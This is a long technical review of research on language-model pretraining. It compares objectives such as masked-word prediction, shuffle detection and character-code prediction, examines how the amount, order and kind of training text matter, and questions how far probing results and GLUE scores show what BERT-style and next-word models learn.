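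The first-character and shuffle-detection objectives come from *Frustratingly Simple Pretraining Alternatives to Masked Language Modeling* (Yamaguchi, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2021). Shuffle detection replaces 10 percent of the tokens with others from the same text and another 10 percent with random tokens from the vocabulary. The model then classifies every token. With the other four objectives, it makes predictions for only about 15 percent of the tokens.

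Alajrami and Aletras trained BERT in three sizes on the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. The BASE model has 12 layers, MEDIUM has eight and SMALL has four. They then applied nine of Conneau and colleagues' ten sentence-level tasks, leaving out word content. The probe had a hidden layer and received a single vector per sentence, the one that BERT computes for a special marker at the start of the text. These are the percentages correct for the best layer of each BASE model:

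| Task | Masked words | Shuffle detection | First character | Character codes | Random labels | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Tree depth | 41.5 | 45.2 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 39.6 | 29.8 |
| Top phrases | 76.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 55.2 |
| Word order | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| Tense | 88.5 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 63.8 |
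| Subject number | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Object number | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| Odd word | 61.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Clause order | 65.5 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 63.3 | 50.3 |
| **Average** | 76.4 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 67.3 | 58.2 |

Masked-word prediction leads on only two of the nine tasks, length and odd word. Character codes beat it on six. In their discussion, Alajrami and Aletras say masked-word prediction scored 83.6 on top phrases, ahead of character codes at 81.4. This seems to be a mistake, because their tables list 83.6 as the score for shuffle detection. The best score for masked-word prediction in any layer was 76.9, which is 4.5 points below character codes.

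The untrained scores come from an earlier study of BERT by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, and slight differences in how the two studies probed their models may affect the comparison. Alajrami and Aletras report how much their scores varied over three runs, but these were apparently three runs of the probe on one pretrained model. Small gaps in score, such as the 0.2 points between the masked-word and character-code objectives on tense, therefore mean very little.

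### Smaller models and fine-tuning

Alajrami and Aletras also fine-tuned every model on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The table compares the averages for both kinds of test.

| Test and model size | Masked words | Shuffle detection | First character | Character codes | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, BASE | 76.4 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 67.3 |
| Probes, MEDIUM | 74.1 | 75.8 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 72.2 |
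| Probes, SMALL | 73.3 | 74.6 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| GLUE, BASE | 79.8 | 79.8 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 56.4 |
| GLUE, MEDIUM | 76.4 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |
| GLUE, SMALL | 74.7 | 72.5 | 72.6 | 70.4 | 68.1 |

In the SMALL models, even pretraining on random labels gives an overall probe score within 1.5 points of pretraining on masked words. Random labels score slightly higher on four of the nine tasks, including top phrases (75.8 against 73.1). They trail most clearly on word order, which tests whether a probe can detect two swapped neighbouring words (71.0 against 78.3). They also trail on odd word, where they score 50.7, barely above guessing, against 55.9 for masked words.

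Fine-tuning separates the objectives more clearly than probing does. At BASE size, the models trained on masked words and character codes differ by 0.3 points on the probes but by 4.6 points on GLUE. The gap is wider on GLUE's test of whether a sentence is acceptable English, where the masked-word model scores 52.8 and the character-code model 42.0 (0 is chance). This is the GLUE task that tests grammar most directly, so it is hard to conclude that the two models know grammar equally well.

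### Character codes as coarse word prediction

The label in character-code prediction depends entirely on the hidden word, so a model has to work out which words are likely in the gap to predict it well, even though the task may look meaningless. Alajrami and Aletras do not make this argument, but it explains a good deal of their result.

Let $f(w)$ be the label of word $w$. The best possible prediction adds up the probabilities of all the words that share a label:

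$$P(\text{label }c\mid\text{context})=\sum_{w:\,f(w)=c}P(w\mid\text{context}).$$

Suppose only four words can fill the gap in "Soon she was ___ the office". The probabilities here are invented, but the labels are real:

| Word | Probability (invented) | Sum of codes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| running | 0.5 | 769 | 4 |
| managing | 0.2 | 834 | 4 |
| leaving | 0.2 | 742 | 2 |
| cleaning | 0.1 | 833 | 3 |

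The best prediction gives label 4 a probability of 0.7. A model that ignored the context could only guess each of the five labels in proportion to how common it is. To do better, it has to learn that the gap needs a verb ending in *-ing* and which of those verbs go with offices. The task is masked-word prediction with most of the information about the answer removed. A five-way label contains at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits, and a first character at most 4.9, while a word from a vocabulary of 50,000 can contain up to 15.6.

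If this explanation is right, objectives with finer labels should teach more, at least about which words fit a context. Two of the nine probing tasks are well suited to checking this. On word order and odd word, averaged context-free vectors score close to chance, so knowing which words are in the sentence helps very little. The results follow the predicted order in all three sizes:

| Task and model size | Masked words | First character | Character codes | Random labels |
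|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order, BASE | 86.5 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| Word order, MEDIUM | 80.8 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 74.2 |
| Word order, SMALL | 78.3 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 71.0 |
| Odd word, BASE | 61.7 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| Odd word, MEDIUM | 56.1 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| Odd word, SMALL | 55.9 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 50.7 |

The GLUE averages also fall in the same order at every model size, though some of the differences are tiny. Clause order is another task that averaged word vectors fail, but its results don't follow this order. At BASE size, the model trained to predict character codes beats the one trained to predict masked words by 3 points.

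By contrast, tense and number are poor tests of what a model learns from its pretraining objective. Averaged word vectors scored 89.1 on tense, higher than any of the fifteen models that Alajrami and Aletras trained. When word identity is nearly enough to solve a task, models that have learned quite different things about context can easily get the same score.

### How fine do the labels need to be?

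Yamaguchi, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *How does the task complexity of masked pretraining objectives affect downstream performance?*, varied the fineness of the labels directly. They trained BERT-base models to predict the first or last $n$ characters of each masked token, then fine-tuned them on GLUE, question answering and grammatical parsing. Some of their results were:

| What the model predicts | GLUE | Question answering | Parsing |
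|---|---|---|---|
| The whole token | 80.8 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| First nine characters | 78.9 | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| First four characters | 79.0 | 87.9 | 88.8 |
| First two characters | 78.4 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| First character | 77.8 | 86.1 | 87.6 |

Predicting more characters generally helped. With four characters, or about 20,000 classes, the model matched masked-word prediction on parsing and beat it on one of the GLUE tasks. On two of the largest GLUE datasets, no character objective matched masked-word prediction. But the differences were modest given how much the labels changed, and going from one character to the whole token added only 1.2 points on parsing.

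Models trained on simpler labels scored lower on question answering mostly because they more often chose an answer that didn't overlap the correct one at all. This happened on 8.8 percent of questions for models trained to predict first characters in the original 29 classes, compared with 6.6 percent for those trained to predict masked words. When Yamaguchi and colleagues left out these complete misses, the two scores differed by only 0.5 points.

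Each model was pretrained only once, and one comparison suggests that this matters. Most tokens have fewer than nine characters, so predicting a token's first nine characters is nearly the same as predicting the whole token. Yet the model trained to predict the first nine scored 1.9 points lower on GLUE, mostly because of the smaller datasets. A gap of about two GLUE points between objectives may therefore reflect luck or minor differences in training.

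A model's score depends on more than the number of classes it predicts. In their 2021 study, Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained a model to classify hidden tokens as common function words, digits, punctuation marks or anything else. These four classes make much more linguistic sense than first characters, but after five days of training the BASE model averaged 72.5 on GLUE, compared with 76.7 when trained to predict first characters. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest the four-class task was too easy.

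A more specific reason may be that this objective gives "running", "cleaning" and "office" the same label, so the model never has to distinguish between them. First characters are arbitrary labels, but they separate many content words. The same may be true of character codes, which have only five classes but split the content words among all of them. If so, an arbitrary label can be more useful for pretraining than a sensible one, provided it makes the model learn finer distinctions.

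### What could random labels teach?

The argument about coarse word prediction may not apply to random labels, depending on whether the labels stayed fixed during training. Alajrami and Aletras write only that they assigned each masked token a class at random. The Hugging Face page for the released model, *bert-rand-base*, refers readers to the paper for details of the objective.

If the procedure drew a fresh label every time it hid a word, the context was useless, and the best prediction was always 20 percent for each class, with an average penalty of 2.3 bits. If each word kept one label throughout, random labels were another version of character codes. If each label belonged to one place in the training text, a model that saw the text several times could lower its penalty by memorising passages. The training loss would help to distinguish these cases, since it could not stay below 2.3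 bits with fresh labels, but Alajrami and Aletras don't report it. The near-chance scores on the odd word task fit fresh labels best, though character codes score only slightly higher in the smaller models.

The results for random labels at BASE size have another problem. Larger models normally do better, but the BASE model scored lower than the SMALL one on both kinds of test. On GLUE's sentence-similarity task, it scored 23.3, while the MEDIUM model scored 76.9. Alajrami and Aletras say their models share the same training scheme, but their appendix lists a learning rate of 0.000005 for random labels at BASE size, a twentieth of the 0.0001 used for masked words. The MEDIUM and SMALL models trained on random labels at the full rate. The BASE model's 56.4 on GLUE may therefore reflect the low rate, or some training difficulty that led the researchers to choose it, as much as the labels.

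The SMALL model is a fairer test, but Alajrami and Aletras report no untrained models at the smaller sizes to compare it with. Its average of 71.9 would be impressive if an untrained SMALL model scored about 58, as the untrained BASE model did. But a network with four layers may well preserve more of its input than one with twelve, so an untrained SMALL model could score higher. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much, if anything, the SMALL model learned from the random labels.

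Training could also help a probe without teaching the model anything about language. An untrained BERT has small weights, so each position takes in a nearly even mixture of all the words, which barely changes when two neighbours are swapped. Any training that enlarges the weights would make the mixture less even, and a probe might then detect the swap. This is only a guess, but it could explain why a model pretrained on random labels scores well above chance on word order but not on odd word.

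### A vector that nothing trains directly

All these probes used the vector for the start marker, but none of the five objectives requires that vector to summarise the sentence. Four of them train the model to make predictions at hidden words. Shuffle detection, at most, trains the model to predict from the marker's vector whether the marker itself is original. Any information about the sentence in that vector is a by-product, and the word vectors may contain much more.

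The scores by layer suggest that the probes are a poor measure of what the models have learned. In the top layer at BASE size, the model trained on character codes averages 75.1, against 70.4 for the model trained on masked words, and it leads on eight of the nine tasks. On sentence length, the masked-word model falls from 96.0 in its second layer to 73.9 in its last. Yet fine-tuning normally starts from the marker's top-layer vector, and after fine-tuning the masked-word model does better. The knowledge must have been somewhere in the network, even though the probe did not recover it from that vector.

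The released BERT's sentence-pair task did train the marker's vector. That model scored 78.7 on clause order, against 65.5 for Alajrami and Aletras's model trained only on masked words, and 84.1 on top phrases, against 76.9. The two models differ by less than 4 points on each of the other seven tasks. Training the marker's vector may have helped with exactly the tasks that concern the sentence as a whole, but the released model also trained for much longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

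The probe may have narrowed the gaps between objectives. It had a hidden layer and learned from 100,000 labelled sentences per task. Results from Hewitt and Liang and from Zhang and Bowman suggest that a stronger probe and more labels can each make a weak representation score well. Alajrami and Aletras acknowledge these criticisms, but they didn't vary the amount of labelled data or measure selectivity. A test with a few hundred sentences per task, using the word vectors as well as the marker, would be a much better way to find out whether models learn as much from predicting character codes as from predicting masked words.

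### Why does shuffle detection do best?

Shuffle detection has the highest average on the probes at every model size. An obvious explanation is that one of the probing tasks resembles this objective. The model is trained to detect words that have moved, and the word-order probe detects whether two adjacent words have been swapped. Shuffle detection leads masked-word prediction by 4.8 points on that task at BASE size.

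But the resemblance can't explain the whole lead. Without the word-order task, shuffle detection still averages 76.4, compared with 75.2 for masked words. Shuffle detection's largest advantage is on top phrases, where the probe names the main parts of a sentence and no words have been moved. On the odd-word task, which also resembles the objective, it is 2.1 points behind. The random words used in training are probably much easier to notice than Conneau and colleagues' matched replacements.

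Shuffle detection may also help because it corrects the model at every token, while masked-word prediction does so at only 15 percent of them. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, small transformers learned more about structure when they had to predict every word. But shuffle detection differs from masked-word prediction in several other ways, so comparing the two doesn't test this explanation.

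The advantage is less reliable on GLUE. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained every objective for five days on the same hardware, and shuffle detection beat predicting masked words by 79.2 to 77.6 at BASE size and by 75.4 to 74.2 at SMALL size. Alajrami and Aletras gave each objective the same number of updates, and the two objectives tied at BASE size while shuffle detection lost by 2.2 points at SMALL size. The time limit may explain part of the difference, because choosing among three classes takes less computation than choosing from a whole vocabulary, so shuffle detection gets more updates in five days. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues report that shuffle detection also led after a similar number of passes through the text. The two studies disagree, and their scores for shuffle detection at SMALL size differ by 2.9 points.

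The score also depends on what the model has to detect. When Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the BASE model to detect only shuffled words, it scored 71.2, compared with 76.4 for only random replacements. The shuffled-word model was slow to start learning, so five days may not have been enough. Di Liello (2023), in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers*, likewise found that detecting random replacements performed comparably to masked-word prediction and needed less pretraining time.

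### Do data and size matter more?

Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the training data and model size may matter more than the objective. Alajrami's later thesis, *Understanding how Language Models Learn Under Constrained or Noisy Settings* (2025), suggests that architecture and data may matter more than whether an objective makes linguistic sense. This slightly different claim is easier to defend, because character codes make no linguistic sense but still depend on which words fit a context, and models trained on them do fairly well.

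The evidence on size doesn't support the first version. Shrinking the masked-word model from BASE to SMALL, which has a third of the layers and narrower vectors, lowers its GLUE average by 5.1 points. Keeping the BASE model but replacing masked words with character codes lowers it by nearly as much, 4.6 points. On the probes, size changes the score by 3.1 points, and the four objectives other than random labels span 2.0 points. That is a small difference between single training runs, particularly when the objectives don't directly train the probed vector.

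Alajrami and Aletras also argue that similar probing scores suggest models mainly learn which words tend to occur together. They also draw on experiments with shuffled training text, but their own probes don't test the claim directly. The odd-word task comes closest, since it depends on which words go together, and it is one of the tasks on which the objectives differ most consistently.

Alajrami and Aletras did not compare training data, since they trained every model on the same books and Wikipedia articles. Yamaguchi and colleagues ended their 2021 study by asking whether the data or the objective has more impact. Answering that would require changing the text while keeping the objective fixed.

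## How much depends on the training text?

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) kept masked-word prediction as the objective and varied the amount of text. They tested twelve models built like RoBERTa, with three trained on each of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. For comparison, they also tested untrained networks and the released RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

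They ran the edge-probing suite on every model and scored the results by F1 and description length. They also ran BLiMP and fine-tuned the models on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. For every test except BLiMP, they rescaled the scores so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores, with the number of training words on a logarithmic scale.

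| Test | Where the curve flattens |
|---|---|
| Edge probing, syntax | 90% of the improvement by about 10 million words |
| Edge probing, all ten scores | 90% by fewer than 20 million |
| Edge probing, semantics | still rising slightly after 100 million |
| Edge probing, pronoun puzzles | rises clearly only between 1 and 30 billion |
| Description length | most of the reduction by 100 million |
| SuperGLUE | most tasks improve fastest above 1 billion and are still improving at 30 billion |

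A probe can recover most syntactic and semantic labels nearly as well after pretraining on 100 million words as after 30 billion. However, rescaling each task's scores to run from 0 to 1 hides the size of the improvements, because a task on which pretraining adds 2 points covers the same range as one on which it adds 20.

The BLiMP scores are not rescaled. The table averages the three models at each size:

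| Phenomenon | 1M | 10M | 100M | 1B | 30B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement ("that chair") | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 53.2 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| Question words and their gaps | 61.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 86.9 |
| Islands | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | 65.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 86.6 |
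| **All phenomena** | 58.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 |

Zhang and colleagues write that 90 percent of the possible improvement on question words and islands comes between 1 million and 100 million words, but their scores don't support this. By 100 million words, the models had made 53 percent of RoBERTa's eventual gain on question words and only 40 percent of its gain on islands. So 100 million words are enough for the common parts of grammar, such as agreement, but not for all of it. This difference makes sense, because most sentences contain several examples of agreement, usually between nearby words, while question words are rarer and often far from their gaps.

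More training text can make a score worse. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) tracked a small GPT-2 model as it trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. The model's accuracy on one of BLiMP's 67 sets, which is about reflexives, rose early and then gradually fell. On some sets, it ended well below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

It is less clear why SuperGLUE needs so much more text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its tasks require common sense, or that models encode grammatical features long before they can use them. Similarly, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) found in *Towards Fundamental Language Models* that scores for memorised facts rose about twice as fast with the logarithm of model size as scores for linguistic skills.

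The amount of training may also explain part of the SuperGLUE result. Zhang and colleagues point to an experiment with T5 in which about 500 million words worked roughly as well as 34 billion on similar tasks. All the T5 models had trained for the same number of steps, whereas the smaller RoBERTa models had stopped early. The evidence that the text itself matters is better for grammar. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a study of small Romanian models, found that accuracy on minimal pairs rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and that the improvement persisted after controlling for the number of updates.

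### What does a model learn first?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, retrained RoBERTa on 46 billion tokens and tested about 62 copies saved during training. Linear probes for word-level labels made 97 percent of their improvement in the first 20 percent of training. BLiMP scores took 36 percent of training to reach a similar point, and scores on most tests of facts and common sense took more than half. The model did not improve on some reasoning tests. When choosing among words such as "never" and "always" to complete sentences like "A chicken ___ has horns", it scored best before training began.

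The first 20 percent of training is still 200,000 updates, or about 25 billion tokens, while Zhang and colleagues found most of the probing improvement with fewer than 20 million words. The two thresholds differ slightly, but the thousandfold gap arises mainly because one study measures how long a network trains and the other measures how much distinct text it needs. A network with a small corpus can train on it many times.

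Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained separate models on equal amounts of Wikipedia, news and stories. All of them learned linguistic knowledge first, but their final scores differed, most for facts. Scores on the linear probes varied less with the kind of text than scores on BLiMP did. The researchers suggest that the probes' own training on labelled examples made up for some of the difference. If so, probing will tend to understate the effect of the pretraining text.

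Increasing the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 gigabytes made little difference, but adding news and stories to reach 36 gigabytes improved every type of knowledge. Liu, Wang and colleagues infer that variety may matter more than quantity. This is plausible, though they didn't check it by training a model on 36 gigabytes of news alone.

Newer studies also find an order in how models learn grammar itself. In *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026), models learned which verbs take an object within the first 100 training steps. They learned finer classes of verbs next, and relative clauses only after 1,000 steps. The order was the same in every run. The objective and the mix of text stayed constant, so changes in them can't explain the stages, but models may learn common constructions first. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that models learn the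 form of constructions such as "let alone" before their meaning.

### Training on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) removed word order from the training text while keeping the amount of text fixed. They trained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling every sentence so that no word stayed in its original place. "Soon she was running the office" might become "the Soon office was she running". The shuffled text still shows which words occur together in a sentence. For a stricter baseline, they drew words at random from the whole corpus, which preserves little more than word frequencies. They trained three models on each kind of text.

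| Test | Natural | Shuffled | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI), fine-tuned | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrases with swapped words (PAWS), fine-tuned | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Probe: grammatical heads | 80.4 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| Probe: tense | 87.8 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Probe: word content | 31.8 | 64.0 | 36.6 |
| Probe: word order | 81.8 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Probe: clause order | 70.9 | 57.0 | 56.3 |
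| Minimal pairs | 88.1 | 70.7 | 50.1 |
| Verb agreement across another noun | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

Shuffling the words in the pretraining text lowered accuracy on GLUE and PAWS by only 3.3 points on average, while pretraining on random words lowered it by 18. Sinha and colleagues conclude that masked-word models succeed on such tasks mostly by learning which words occur together. But their models could also learn about word order during fine-tuning, because that text was not shuffled. When they shuffled it as well, accuracy fell noticeably on all but two of the tasks. Fine-tuned scores are therefore a poor measure of how much a model learned about word order in pretraining.

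Shuffling the training text did the most damage on verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model must match the verb to "keys" and not to the nearer "cabinet". When models trained on shuffled text chose between the singular and plural verb without a probe, they were right only 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On another agreement test, which used randomly substituted words, models trained on natural and shuffled text had almost the same average score, but scores varied by more than 10 points between runs, so that result is uninformative.

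Most of the damage from shuffling does not show up in the average score on the probing suite of Conneau and colleagues. Over all ten tasks, models trained on shuffled text averaged 69.0 and those trained on natural text 68.5. The shuffled models scored higher only because of the word content task, and without it the natural models lead by 3 points. Sinha and colleagues probed only the final layer, where a model trained on natural text may have discarded much of the information being probed.

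### How did word order survive the shuffling?

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled text still contained clues to word order. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the words before splitting them. The pieces of a word therefore stayed together and in order, so the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together.

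Shuffling a short sentence also leaves some of its word order intact. If every word must move, "she was running" can become only "was running she" or "running she was", and each version keeps one pair of adjacent words from the original. Ravishankar and colleagues also found that some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones, which gives a model a weaker clue about position even when the words are in random order.

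To test whether information about word order survived the shuffling, they gave the models natural sentences and trained a linear probe to tell which of two words came first. The probe was right 80 percent of the time for the natural model, 72 percent for the shuffled model and 50 percent for a model without position vectors, which encode each word's position. This is limited evidence that the shuffled model learned word order, because the input sentences were in their normal order and a network could pass each word's position on to the probe without having learned anything about English word order. Testing an untrained network with position vectors would have shown how much of the 72 percent depends on training.

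Their results on harder tasks are more convincing. Shuffling lowered scores on two SuperGLUE tasks by under 2 points, much as it had on GLUE, but it lowered scores on a second group of tasks by 8.1 points on average. Accuracy on Winograd pronoun puzzles fell from 73.5 to 62.9, slightly below the 65.1 of a model trained on random words. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", only word order shows who did the explaining. Some order survived the shuffling, so models probably learn more from word order than even these losses suggest.

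*The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) also goes against Sinha and colleagues' conclusion, at least for verbs. Removing syntactic information from the training text harmed the models' representations of verbs more than removing information about which words occur together.

A model may need text in a consistent order rather than a natural one. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) found that the perplexity gap between reversed and normal text shrank as next-word models grew, and was below 3 percent at 14 billion parameters. When the researchers shuffled each sentence at random, the gap between shuffled and normal text grew with model size.

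### Does architecture matter more than quantity?

In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) trained four kinds of neural network and a simple 5-gram model on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of newswire. The networks were an LSTM, a second LSTM designed to favour nested structure, GPT-2, and a network that learned from sentences together with their parse trees.

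The study used 34 sets of tests, most of them stricter than ordinary minimal pairs. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", the word "found" is surprising because "kicked" looks like the main verb. "Found" should be less surprising to a model if "forgotten" replaces "kicked", or if the sentence begins "The child who was kicked". Adding "who was" should also reduce the difference in how surprising "found" is after "kicked" and after "forgotten". The model gets credit only if it meets all three conditions, so guessing scores about 25 percent across the tests.

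Architecture explained more of the variation in scores than the amount of training text did, though both had clear effects ($p<0.001$). Hu, Gauthier and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores and removed one factor at a time. They compared the fits using AIC, where lower is better. Removing architecture left a worse fit (−574) than removing the amount of text (−581).

This may seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose BLiMP scores rose by 13 points between 1 and 10 million words, but the two studies measure different things. As a simplification, suppose that

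$$\text{score}=a_{\text{architecture}}+b\log_{10}(\text{words}).$$

A learning curve estimates how much one architecture's score rises with each tenfold increase in training text. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues compared the spread in scores across architectures with the spread across amounts of text, which depends on the range of sizes tested. If the best and worst architectures differed by 15 points and each tenfold increase in text added 5 (both numbers are invented), going from 1 million to 42 million words would add about 8 points, so architecture would matter more. Going from 1 million to 30 billion would add about 22, so text would matter more, even though the gap between architectures and the gain per tenfold increase stayed the same.

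The studies' results are also consistent where their tests overlap. Grammatical agreement was the only area where training on the smallest corpus clearly hurt performance in Hu, Gauthier and colleagues' study, and it was where Zhang and colleagues' models improved fastest over the same range of corpus sizes.

Here "architecture" also includes differences in supervision and vocabulary. The network trained with parse trees had extra supervision, which is closer to a different objective. The retrained GPT-2 used the released GPT-2's vocabulary of word pieces, which came from a far larger corpus. It scored about the same as the released model after training on less than 1 percent as much text, but did much worse when the researchers gave it whole words instead.

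### Simpler text, and text without words

Recent studies disagree about how much the kind of training text matters for grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) concludes that child-like text makes little difference to BLiMP scores when models have similar architectures. In Romanian, however, *BLiMP-RO* found that models trained on a child-scale mixed corpus consistently beat models trained on the same amount of captions from children's videos.

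*Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also controls for content, by training next-word models on either original texts or simplified versions of them. Without fine-tuning, models trained on the simplified texts tended to do better on linguistic tests, while those trained on the originals tended to do better on world knowledge. The better training text can therefore depend on the probing task, as can the better objective.

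Next-word prediction can teach something useful from text that contains no language. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models first on strings of brackets and then on English. Every opening bracket had a partner, but pairs could cross, as in "([{])}". A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way reached the same loss with 33 percent fewer tokens than one trained only on English, and it did better on grammatical tests. In smaller models, starting with the brackets improved BLiMP scores, while starting with the same number of steps on extra English did not. Random strings made the models worse at predicting English, so the benefit depends on structure in the strings.

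Hu, Petty and colleagues suggest that training on brackets first prepares a model for the nested structure of sentences. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested this on models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The benefit remained, and a model with 3 billion parameters needed at least 21 billion fewer training tokens. But models that did better on general tasks did not consistently score better on grammar. General results improved only with artificial data that made the model better at retrieving words from much earlier in the text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) fits this explanation. It found that training first on grids of cells that change by fixed rules, which have no linguistic grammar, helped more than training first on web text.

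### What would crossing objective with text show?

Most of these studies vary the text under one objective, and most of the earlier comparisons vary the objective on one text. Neither design can show whether the gap between two objectives depends on the text. For objectives $A$ and $B$ and texts $t_1$ and $t_2$, that requires four scores:

$$[s(A,t_1)-s(B,t_1)]-[s(A,t_2)-s(B,t_2)].$$

In Zhang and Bowman's study, the BiLM's lead over skip-thought on parts of speech shrank from 5.6 points to about 1.4 as the corpus grew. If the lead had stayed the same, researchers could compare the two objectives on a corpus of either size and get the same answer.

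The ranking of two objectives can also reverse. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared next-word models with masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in varying numbers of hidden words. When text was scarce and the models trained on it repeatedly, the diffusion models overtook the next-word models, which had begun to overfit.

Varying the training text and the objective together can also show that a result about text holds more narrowly than it seemed to. Earlier work had suggested that models can learn English syntax from unusually little text when that text is speech to children. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared such speech with Wikipedia in English, French and German, using both masked-word and next-word prediction. Speech to children did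 not consistently help, and Wikipedia did better in most cases.

A study that trained models with each objective on several amounts of text could also measure the difference between objectives in words of training text instead of points on a probing score. For example, predicting character codes taught BERT less than predicting whole words in the same text. If ten times as much text closed the gap, the simpler objective would only need more text to teach the same things. If the gap remained however much text was used, the objective would limit what the model can learn.

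## Do masked-word and next-word models differ when all else is matched?

*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024), the broadest comparison of masked-word and next-word models, does not match them on other factors, but it shows how large a difference there is to explain. It begins with a review of 274 probing studies published between 2015 and August 2023. The studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but unevenly. Researchers had tested BERT on 72 percent of the tasks, and only two other models on more than 20 percent. Graichen and colleagues found a similar gap in work on syntax, where only 13 percent of the 337 articles they reviewed test encoders and decoders side by side.

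Holmes is a suite of 208 probing datasets in five areas. The counts below come from *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026).

| Area | Datasets | Example of what the probe must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | whether a verb agrees with its subject |
| Syntax | 75 | a word's part of speech |
| Semantics | 67 | a phrase's role in an event |
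| Reasoning | 19 | whether a sentence contains a negation |
| Discourse | 28 | whether a passage is a main point or a supporting one |

Waldis and colleagues froze 59 models, took the vectors from each model's last layer, and trained a linear probe on each dataset with five random seeds. They compare models by their mean winning rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. For $K$ datasets and $M$ models this is roughly

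$$W(A)=\frac{1}{K(M-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{B\neq A}\mathbf{1}[s_k(A)>s_k(B)].$$

A win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 20, so the rate shows how consistently a model leads but not by how much.

| Models | Mean winning rate |
|---|---|
| Five encoders, up to 220 million parameters | 52% |
| Six decoders, up to 220 million parameters | 21% |
| Pythia decoders, up to 12 billion parameters | about 20 to 60% |
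| T5 (encoder and decoder), up to 11 billion parameters | about 40 to 70% |

The small encoders' lead was clearest in morphology and syntax. Waldis and colleagues write that decoders with 70 billion parameters don't represent words as stably as encoders with 110 million, but they base this claim only on accuracy on the 20 most common words in the part-of-speech data. BERT and RoBERTa tagged these words more accurately and more evenly than GPT-2, and neither Pythia with 12 billion parameters nor Llama-2 with 70 billion matched them. On the full suite, the best Pythia models won about 60 percent of their comparisons, more than the small encoders' average. If both rates come from the same set of comparison models, larger size seems to make up for a good deal of the decoders' disadvantage.

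It is less surprising that size doesn't help with common words. In "She said that office was closed", "that" modifies "office", but in "She said that offices were closed", it introduces a clause. A decoder computes its vector for "that" from "She said that", which is identical in both sentences, so no probe could tag both correctly, however large the model.

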